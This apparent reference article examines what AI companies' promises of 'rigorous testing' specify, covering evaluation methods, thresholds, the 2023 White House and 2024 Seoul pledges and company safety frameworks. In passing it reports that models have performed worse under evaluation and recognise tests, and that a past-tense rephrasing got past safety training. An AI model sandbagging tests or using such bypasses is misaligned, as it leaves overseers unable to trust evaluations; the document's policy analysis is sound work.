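# What Technology Companies' Promises of "Rigorous Testing" for AI Specify and Leave Open

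## What a commitment to test can specify

Pre-deployment testing is any testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to outside users. Its purpose is to find out what harm the model could do, or help people do, while the developer can still hold it back. Large technology companies mention such testing in press statements, pledges to governments and the documents they publish alongside their models, but they vary widely in how much detail they give. Amazon, for instance, told Reuters in September 2026 that safe models come "from rigorous testing and strong safeguards", but did not say which tests it meant or what result would stop a release.

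### How a company tests a model before release

The work usually begins with capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. In the simplest kind, testers ask the model a few hundred questions on a subject such as laboratory work with viruses and count the right answers. In others, the model has to carry out a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network. The most laborious is the human uplift study, which compares how far one group of volunteers gets on a task with the model's help and how far another group gets without it. All three appear as examples in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out guidelines for companies that have to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign the code also commit to open-ended testing, in which testers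 look for behaviour that nobody had thought to write a test for.

An exam is cheap and easy to repeat, but it does not directly measure real harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that models can get multiple-choice questions right through shortcuts, which inflates their scores, and that results on standard tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use.

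A score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most that a model can do. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a virology exam that it could have passed, so testers may use a version that does not refuse. They can also give the model more computing time for each answer, connect it to a search engine, write software around it that lets it plan and retry (known as scaffolding), or train it further on similar tasks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code as requiring elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A determined misuser will try these methods after release, so a company that skips them in testing has not measured the risk of misuse.

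Weak elicitation mostly makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Better tools do not entirely remove this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments models performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, and that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Red-teaming is an attempt by people or programs to make a model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards. Its advantage over an exam is that the attackers can adapt to the model. That freedom also makes results hard to compare, because they depend on who is on the team, what instructions it has, how many rounds of attack it runs and which tools the model can use. A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access.

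Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and protection against theft. They need their own test, because a company that has found a dangerous capability may still want to release the model and rely on safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input designed to get round the safeguards. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time.

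After testing, someone has to decide how to act on the results. If the company has set a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it has said in advance that it will act, the decision is largely a matter of comparing the results with that threshold. If the model has reached it, the company can withhold the model, restrict it to certain customers, or add safeguards and test again. Outsiders have little part in this decision. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

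### The ten questions

Each of these steps involves choices, and a company that promises to test can commit to specific choices or leave them open. The ten questions below cover the choices that matter most. The checklist is original to this reference, but it overlaps with the nine recurring elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, compares companies' policies.

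1. Which models does the promise cover, and does it extend to later versions of a model already on sale?
2. Which harms does the company test for?
3. Which tests does it run?
4. How much elicitation do the testers do?
5. What result is too dangerous?
6. What does the company do after such a result?
7. Who tests: the company alone, or also an external evaluator, an outside body that tests the model itself?
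8. When do the tests take place, and does internal deployment count, that is, use of the model inside the company before or without public release?
9. What does the company publish?
10. Who may change the rule, and by what procedure?

An answer to one question can be worthless without an answer to another. A strict threshold (question 5) will not stop any model if the testers made so little effort (question 4) that no model ever reaches it. Publishing a threshold hardly binds a company that may change it on the day of the results. Question 8 matters because an unreleased model can also be dangerous. A thief can steal it, and if it acts on its own, it can do damage on the company's own systems.

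Question 7 also requires distinguishing external evaluators from external auditors. An evaluator tests the model, whereas an auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules or an agreed standard. A company could hire an auditor and receive a clean report without anyone outside the company having tested the model. The EU code's safety chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

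### An invented example

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, is about to release a model and has put one of two commitments on its website. The first is the single sentence "we test rigorously before release", and the second is a page long. The table compares what a reader can learn from each.

| Question | "We test rigorously before release" | Larkfield's full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which models | No answer | Every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and every later version of it |
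| 2. Which harms | No answer | Help with biological weapons; cyberattacks |
| 3. Which tests | No answer | A 200-question virology exam on which experts average 22%; 50 break-in tasks on practice networks |
| 4. How much elicitation | No answer | Two weeks with a version that does not refuse, with search and programming tools |
| 5. What is too dangerous | No answer | A score above the expert average on the exam, or more than 10 successful break-ins |
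| 6. What follows | No answer | No release until the safeguards withstand 10,000 attacks without a failure |
| 7. Who tests | "We", so presumably the company | The company's team, then an external evaluator with the same access |
| 8. When | Before release; nothing on internal deployment | Before internal deployment beyond the test team, and again before release |
| 9. What is public | No answer | All scores, the methods, and ten randomly chosen transcripts per test |
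| 10. Who may change it | No answer | The board, with published reasons, and never for a model already in testing |

The sentence partly answers two of the ten questions. More seriously, nobody could ever catch Larkfield breaking it, since an afternoon of testing would satisfy it as well as a year would. The word "rigorous" can be more specific. A framework text on the website of METR (2025), which draws on the EU code, lists what careful evaluation involves: testing at fixed points during development, strong elicitation, appropriate safety margins, and scientific standards of validity and reproducibility. Validity here means that a score reflects the ability in question and holds outside the test. Reproducibility means that another team would get the same score.

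The full commitment lets outsiders read the threshold and object to it, but it does not make Larkfield safe. A company could fill in all ten rows and still set a threshold that no model will reach for years.

Suppose Larkfield's model scores 40% on the virology exam. The full commitment would stop the release, because 40% is above the experts' 22%. If Larkfield had set its threshold at 50%, it could have released the model. Adding a ten-point safety margin to that threshold would stop the release again, because Larkfield would have to act at 40%. The European Commission's code calls for such a margin to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements in a model after its assessment, but the company chooses the size of the margin.

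Many thresholds contain no number. Suppose that Larkfield regards a model as too dangerous once it gives a novice significant help in making a biological weapon, and its model scores 40% on a written exam. One reviewer could argue that a model that beats experts on laboratory questions must greatly help a beginner. Another could argue that beginners fail at the practical work, and that only an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it, would settle the question. Both readings are defensible, and Larkfield would choose between them. Larkfield could also change what it compares the model with. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies describe the risk they will tolerate in terms of marginal risk, which is what a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. If a competitor already sells a model that scores 41%, Larkfield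 can conclude that its own model adds no risk.

### Why the number of trials matters

Even a clear numerical threshold can leave the outcome in doubt when the test is short. A model that answers 80 of 200 questions correctly scores 40%. If the questions are independent and a fair sample of the subject, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 47%. A threshold of 45% would lie inside that interval, so the result could not establish whether the model's true score is above or below it. With the same score on 2,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about 38% to 42%.

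The problem is sharper for safeguards, where the result that a company hopes to report is zero failures. Suppose that testers attack Larkfield's safeguards 100 times and never get through. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives the derivation of the standard estimate. Let p be the chance that a single attack succeeds. The chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set

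(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended it to surgeons as a caution against reported complication rates of zero and said it was valid for n above 30.

For 100 attacks, the rule gives an upper limit of 3%. (As a check, safeguards with a true failure rate of 3% would survive all 100 attacks with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or a little under 5%.) A 3% failure rate would be a poor defence, because an attacker with ten independent attempts would get through at least once about 26% of the time. For the 10,000 attacks in Larkfield's full commitment, the upper limit falls to 0.03%, or three in 10,000. At that rate, a million attacks by the public could still produce 300 successes, and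 whether that is tolerable depends on what a single success allows somebody to do.

The rule requires independent events with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary* from a business statistics textbook. Attacks on AI models tend to violate these assumptions. Ten thousand slight variations on one prompt are far from 10,000 independent trials, because a safeguard that stops the first will probably stop the rest. The probability also changes once real attackers learn from their failures and share what works. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. A test set without such a rephrasing would have shown no failures of that type, however large it was. The 0.03% figure therefore holds only for attacks like those in the test, and a company that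 reports "no failures" tells the public little unless it also reports how many attacks it made and how it chose them.

### The documents in which a promise can stand

Larkfield could put the same words in several places, with different consequences. A press statement is the weakest because it creates no duty to run any particular test, and the company can say something else the next week. A pledge to a government is more awkward to drop because the government may ask about it, but such pledges are generally voluntary. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier pledges unevenly.

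A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what its thresholds are and what it does when a model reaches one. A commitment as detailed as Larkfield's would normally appear in a framework. The company writes the framework itself and can rewrite it. A model report, also called a system card or model card, is published with a particular model and describes that model's tests and results. Because it mostly records what the company has already done, outsiders need it to check whether the company kept to its framework.

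Only law is enforceable in its own right, but a law can also make a company's promises enforceable. California did this with Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty also applies if a large developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. In principle, this covers press statements. But it is hard to see how the Attorney General could prove "we test rigorously" false, while it would be easy to show that a developer had broken a promise to run 10,000 attacks if it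 had run only 100. This type of enforcement therefore puts the companies with the most specific promises at the most risk, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague wording wherever the law allows it.

In the European Union, the AI Act is binding, and the code of practice is one way to comply with it. Companies may refuse the code and show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but they must still meet the act's duties, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. A company that signs the code commits to release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, using measurable risk tiers that it defines itself.

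## The first pledges to test and to set thresholds, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI used the phrase "rigorous testing" more than three years before Amazon did. It published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) on 5 April 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy* (2023) reported that this was hours after President Joe Biden had called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products. OpenAI wrote that before releasing any new system, it tested rigorously, asked external experts for feedback, used human feedback to improve the model's behaviour, and built systems to monitor its use.

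OpenAI said in its April statement that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4, its latest model at the time, safer between the end of training and public release. The *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of training to August 2022 and describes evaluation, adversarial testing and repeated improvement from then on. OpenAI also reported in the April statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to produce factual content.

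These figures do not show how dangerous GPT-4 was. OpenAI did not say how often GPT-3.5 answered disallowed requests. If it answered 50 of every 100, an 82% reduction leaves 9; if it answered 5, the reduction leaves about 1. A refusal rate also measures a model's safeguards, not what the model could do without them. The six months are also hard to interpret, because they include work on improving the model as well as testing it. OpenAI did not commit to spending as long on its next model, and the phrase "rigorous testing" does not specify a duration. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, citing The Washington Post, reports that OpenAI rushed the internal testing of a later model, GPT-4o, in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

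OpenAI did not state which dangerous capabilities it had tested for, what result would have held GPT-4 back, or who would have made that decision. It wrote that laboratory work could not predict every way people would abuse a model, so it released new systems gradually and learned from their use. This is a reasonable way to find problems such as spam, but a bad way to find out that a model helps people make a pathogen. OpenAI also asked for regulation to ensure that developers carry out rigorous safety evaluations.

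### The White House commitments

The next step came from the Biden administration. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, whose full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the first, the companies commit to internal and external red-teaming and promise to give "significant attention" to five areas:

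- how a model could make it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- how it could help to find and exploit weaknesses in software
- what it can do when connected to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- whether it can make copies of itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Naming the harms gave outsiders grounds to ask about each one, which OpenAI's April statement had not done. A year after the harms were named, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had no specific test for this, but said that it did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor.

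The commitment was less specific about the testing itself. The companies called model evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry" and promised to advance the research and develop a detailed red-teaming regime. They would draw on independent experts, but the text sets no minimum for the number of experts, their working time or their access. The regime applies to "all major public releases of new models within scope", which leaves out internal deployment and probably minor updates.

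The companies promised to publish a report for each significant new release within scope, covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where disclosure would not be responsible. This exception is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone build one, but the company alone decides what falls under it.

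The largest omission concerns what happens after a bad result. The reports were to include the tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", yet the text contains no description of an unfit model. A company could have found that its model gave real help with a chemical weapon, reported this in general terms and released the model anyway, without clearly breaking any of the eight commitments. (The document's introduction does state a general duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them, but attaches no test to it.)

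Critics at the time concentrated on enforcement. ABC News reported on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said that many technology companies had a history of not living up to voluntary pledges. The objection holds even if every company did its red-teaming properly, because an outside red team is an external evaluator and may never learn whether the company acted on its findings. An external auditor would have had to check that, and the text did not provide for one.

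### Which models the White House pledges left out

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one would have to surpass. The seven companies had therefore promised nothing about testing any model then on sale. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also interpreted the pledge as applying only to the next generation of models.

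Even for future models, the word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the pledge would gradually have come to cover most major releases, as abilities beyond GPT-4's became common. If it means the time of each new release, the pledge covers only models more powerful than any already released, and it never requires testing from a company whose models are always second-best. "Overall more powerful" is also hard to apply to a model that is better than its rivals at chemistry but worse at everything else.

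On 12 September 2023 the White House announced a second group of signatories in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined later, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* lists all 16 signatories.

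Few of the newcomers were likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4 soon, so the July scope clause would have required almost nothing of them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

Suppose a single score could rank all models, the best model on the market scores 100, and the best model from Larkfield, the invented company, scores 60. Larkfield then builds a model that scores 80. The July clause does not cover it, because 80 is below 100, but the September clause does, because 80 is above 60. If Larkfield then releases a cheaper model that scores 75, neither clause covers it, even if it is unusually good at virology.

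The September text also differs from the July text in that companies are to attend to the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company therefore doesn't have to check, for example, whether its image generator can copy itself. But this qualification is circular for a general-purpose model, because a company often cannot know whether a capability is relevant until it has tested for it.

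### What the companies reported back

For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), the magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Inflection declined to comment. The other six all said that they used both internal and external red-teamers, though the details varied a great deal:

- Anthropic said that the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, had helped to test Claude 3.5 before release, and that METR had made an initial exploration of how well the model could act on its own.
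- OpenAI described a preparedness team that tests for cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Google described internal red-teaming of its Gemini model on elections, societal risks and national security.
- Meta said it had evaluated Llama 3 in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation.
- Microsoft named NewsGuard, an organisation concerned with journalistic integrity, which had evaluated the risk of abusive deepfakes from its image generator.
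- Amazon, like Meta and Anthropic, said that it had worked with the nonprofit Thorn on risks to children.

The magazine rated progress on this commitment "good". That seems generous, since the rating relied on the companies' own descriptions of what they did, which included hardly any results. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the answers, similarly said that companies should show that their measures exist and have the intended effect. He also doubted whether the pledge had led to these measures, because companies might have taken them anyway. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley said that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated".

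Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. His example was the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in AI systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, but the promise was worded vaguely enough that these programmes arguably complied. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said outsiders knew neither the results of the red-teaming nor exactly what the companies were testing for.

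At the end of 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the signatories for a written account of their progress. Ellen Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon that the company had done "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" on its Nova models. Schrantz added that other companies had helped Amazon develop red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for deception by models. This reply was more specific than Amazon's 2026 statement to Reuters because it named some of the harms, but Amazon did not name the tests or partner companies, or give any results.

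The replies published with Schrantz's email vary as much as those to the magazine had. Google addressed all eight commitments in turn and described continuing red-teaming on elections, societal risks and national security, again without giving results. OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research as outside testers and listed the model reports it had published. Microsoft's reply dealt with a separate accord on elections and did not mention red-teaming for weapons or cyberattacks. Palantir pointed out that developing foundation models was not a core part of its business, so it is unclear how much its signature on the testing commitment had meant.

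Inflection promised external red-teaming in July 2023. In its January 2025 answer, it described "a rigorous internal testing protocol" and wrote that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams to evaluate" its models, so it could report only a plan for external evaluation. It disclosed this only because someone asked about the commitments one by one.

Replies of this sort are weak evidence that a company kept its word. In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center says it assumed good faith and accepted companies' claims without independent checks when it rated them on the elections accord. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which later scored the 16 companies, argues that companies should disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet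 a commitment.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and made no provision for a change of president. After Donald Trump's election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep to the pledge. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Amazon mentioned "continued collaboration with policymakers" and necessary safeguards, but not the commitments.

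### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Governments had also begun to ask for access to models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four major developers involved had not yet given the institute pre-deployment access.

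At the next summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 organisations had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Eight numbered clauses set out what the signatories would do.

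Clause I commits companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, again "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluators and governments. Elsewhere the signatories affirm external red-teaming as current best practice, but clause I lets each company decide how much weight to give outside results.

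Clause II had no counterpart in what companies had promised the White House. Under it, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, then checks whether a model has crossed one and how close it has come. The company should seek input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk.

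Under clause III, companies explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds. In clause IV, which made the headlines, a company promises to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards will stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under this promise, a company with a threshold for chemical weapons could no longer report that its model gave real help with them and then release the model anyway.

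Under the remaining clauses, companies will keep improving their methods (V) and assign people and resources to the task (VI). They will tell the public how they carry out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (VII). They will also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework (VIII), so a company that involves no one can meet this clause by saying so.

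The Seoul text defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most capable ones, so it covers a model that only equals the leader, which the July 2023 pledge would not have. The September 2023 clause would have covered Larkfield's model with a score of 80, but under the Seoul text that model is out of scope again.

### What Seoul left to each company

The promise to stop depends on a threshold that each company sets for itself. The company may define it by what the model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The only firm requirement is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached the threshold.

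Suppose two companies build equally capable models, each able to guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and both train their models to refuse. The first company sets its threshold by capability, so a model crosses it if a version without refusals can guide a beginner. Its model has crossed the threshold, and the company must show that its safeguards are good enough. The second sets its threshold by the risk from the product as sold, with refusals in place. If the refusals hold in the company's own tests, its model has not crossed the threshold. Both companies have kept the Seoul commitments, but someone comparing their announcements would wrongly conclude that the second model was less capable.

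Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. On the summit's final day, 27 nations and the European Union declared that they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds and to work out proposals before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies' own frameworks were due at the same summit, so the companies had to choose their thresholds without waiting for the governments.

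The Seoul text is also vaguer than the White House text about harms. It refers throughout to "severe risks" but does not list them. A company that signed both pledges had promised the White House to look into self-replication, for example, but did not have to set a threshold for it under the Seoul pledge.

Most of the large technology companies signed in Seoul on the first day. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported their names after a change to the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Apple signed only the White House pledge. xAI signed in Seoul, but FedScoop found no public sign that it had joined the White House commitments.

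| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 |
| Apple | By late 2024 | Not among the 20 signatories |
| xAI | No public record of signing | May 2024 |

Some signatories had a framework before the Seoul summit, and others never wrote one. As of December 2025, METR counted 12 of the 20 companies that had promised frameworks as having published them.

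OpenAI was among the early companies to make such pledges, and its progress reports were more specific than its statement of April 2023. They identified who decided on a release and gave the name of the risk level that would stop one. On the day of the Seoul announcement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk on its own scale until safeguards had brought the score back to "Medium". More than 70 external experts had helped to assess GPT-4o. An internal advisory group reviewed the results and made recommendations, the company's leadership made the final decision, and the board provided oversight.

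The same framework also limited development. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris summit, says that the company would continue to develop a model only if its score after safeguards was "high" or below, and that a board committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Government institutes in the United States and Britain had evaluated two of OpenAI's models, o1-preview and o1. In the same document, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, including its thresholds, later that year. The Seoul commitments allow this if the company explains the change publicly.

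### The ten questions for both pledges

| Question | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which models | July: those more powerful overall than the industry frontier. September: those more powerful than the company's own best | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| 2. Which harms | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; use of tools; self-replication; societal risks | "Severe risks", with no list |
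| 3. Which tests | Red-teaming, with no tests named | Risk assessment and red-teaming, with no tests named |
| 4. How much elicitation | No answer | No answer |
| 5. What is too dangerous | No answer | Whatever crosses the company's own threshold |
| 6. What follows | No answer | Safeguards; if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold, no development or deployment |
| 7. Who tests | The company and independent experts, with no minimum access | The company and external red-teamers; other outside results "as appropriate" |
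| 8. When | For major public releases; nothing on internal deployment | Before deployment, and "as appropriate" before and during training; internal deployment not mentioned |
| 9. What is public | A report for each significant release, with an exception for dangerous details | The framework and how the company applies it, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |
| 10. Who may change it | No procedure; meant to last until regulation | Each company, if it publishes the change and its reasons |

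### The case for voluntary pledges

Several defenders of the pledges told Transformer that voluntary commitments were a good first step, because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how possible rules might work in practice. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, called the White House commitments "a foundation" for later work with policymakers and governments around the world. Alec Christie of the law firm Clyde & Co argued in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* that a law on AI could be out of date as soon as it came into force.

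The pledges had short timelines. The White House commitments took effect at once, and the Seoul signatories had less than nine months to publish their frameworks. Governments also obtained signatures from companies in the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and no single legislature could have compelled them all to sign.

The argument about prototypes also has some support, since California's Senate Bill 53 later came close to turning the Seoul promise of a published framework into law. But policymakers learn from a prototype only if they can see how well it works, and here they mostly could not. They had the wording of the promises and the companies' descriptions of their own testing, but not the results, which Fergusson complained were missing.

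Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the voluntary approach itself. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, they argued that companies can easily manipulate existing evaluations and that testing is "meaningless" unless someone has the power to block a dangerous model. They compared AI with medicines, where a regulator sets the standard and decides whether a product can be sold. They wanted Britain to make access to models, training data and documentation a condition of doing business there.

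Even sympathetic observers thought firmer measures would be needed. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but told Computer Weekly that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be relied on indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be needed.

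## What the companies' safety frameworks specified by the end of 2025

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide which risks would be intolerable, and the companies did so in their safety frameworks. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with such frameworks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Apple, which had never signed the commitments, was not among them. It therefore broke no promise, but it also gave outsiders no threshold to judge it by.

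### Amazon's three thresholds

In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon sets a "Critical Capability Threshold" for each of three harms:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction gives "material uplift" over other public research and tools, so that someone without specialist knowledge could "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".
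- Offensive cyber operations. Here the material uplift must allow a "moderately skilled actor", such as a person with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, to discover "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and to automate their exploitation.
- Automated AI research and development. The model must be able to replace human researchers by "fully automating" the research, development and deployment of frontier models that will themselves pose severe risk.

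A model must meet every part of a definition to count. A model that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent but not dispersing it would fall short of "produce and deploy". A model that helped one beginner in five succeed might also fall short, because Amazon does not define "reliably".

Amazon's third threshold is probably the hardest to reach. A model that did nine-tenths of the work of building its successor, with people doing the rest, would still fall below it. Google's first level for AI research, which covers the same risk, applies earlier, once people have used a model to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model that doubled the pace of research while still needing human researchers could reach Google's level but not Amazon's.

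Amazon tests in two stages. In "maximal capability evaluations" its testers look for the outer bounds of what a model can do, and in a "safeguards evaluation" they check whether the protections around it are adequate. They may use automated benchmarks (public ones and private test sets built with experts), red-teaming by staff, specialist firms and academics, or uplift studies. Amazon says a single evaluation will usually not be enough, but it does not name any benchmark, state a score, or promise an uplift study for every model. "Maximal" sets a high standard in principle for drawing out a model's abilities, but Amazon does not describe how its testers will meet it, for instance by using a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

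The tests take place during training and before deployment, and again before any major update that could "meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". If the testers find that a model has reached the CBRN threshold, they must report this to the senior vice president responsible for the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review and approve a plan for safeguards. The testers measure how well the safeguards work, and the leaders use the result in a "go/no-go decision". If the safeguards do not sufficiently reduce the risk, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has put better ones in place.

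Unlike the White House commitments, this promise rules out releasing a model without further safeguards after a dangerous result. But it depends on what Amazon considers "appropriate" safeguards. The only example Amazon gives is safeguards that prevent "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". An attack that works once in 50 tries might not count as reliable, even though an attacker could make 50 tries in an afternoon.

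The promise also covers only deployment. Amazon does not commit to stop developing a dangerous model or using it internally, although in Seoul it had agreed not to develop such a model at all in extreme cases. METR commented on the framework while Amazon was writing it, but the framework gives outsiders no part in deciding whether to release a model. Amazon commits to publishing information about the safety evaluation in a model's documentation at launch, but does not specify how much. It also commits to revisiting the framework at least once a year.

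### Early warnings at Google and Microsoft

A model can cross a threshold months after passing its tests, because developers keep training it and users find better ways to prompt it. Google and Microsoft try to address this by adding a warning stage before the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, says company frameworks typically use two types of threshold in sequence (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025).

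Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in September by Google's AI laboratory, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also has a provisional section on models that might undermine human control. For each risk, Google defines "critical capability levels", which work like Amazon's thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened these definitions for this version, but they still contain no numbers.

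Google runs "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to a critical level. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, set low enough to warn Google if the model might reach the critical level before the next assessment. For example, if Google believed a model would become dangerous at about 60% on some test, and its models gained about ten points between assessments, an alert threshold of 50% would give just enough warning. Google publishes neither the tests nor the alert values, so outsiders cannot check whether the margin is wide enough.

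Google can still release a model after an alert, but it must study the model more closely and draw up a response plan. The plan may consist only of further tests if the model is still far from the critical level. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and an internal governance body must approve it before external deployment. For the AI research levels, the same rule covers large-scale internal deployment, which Amazon's promise leaves out.

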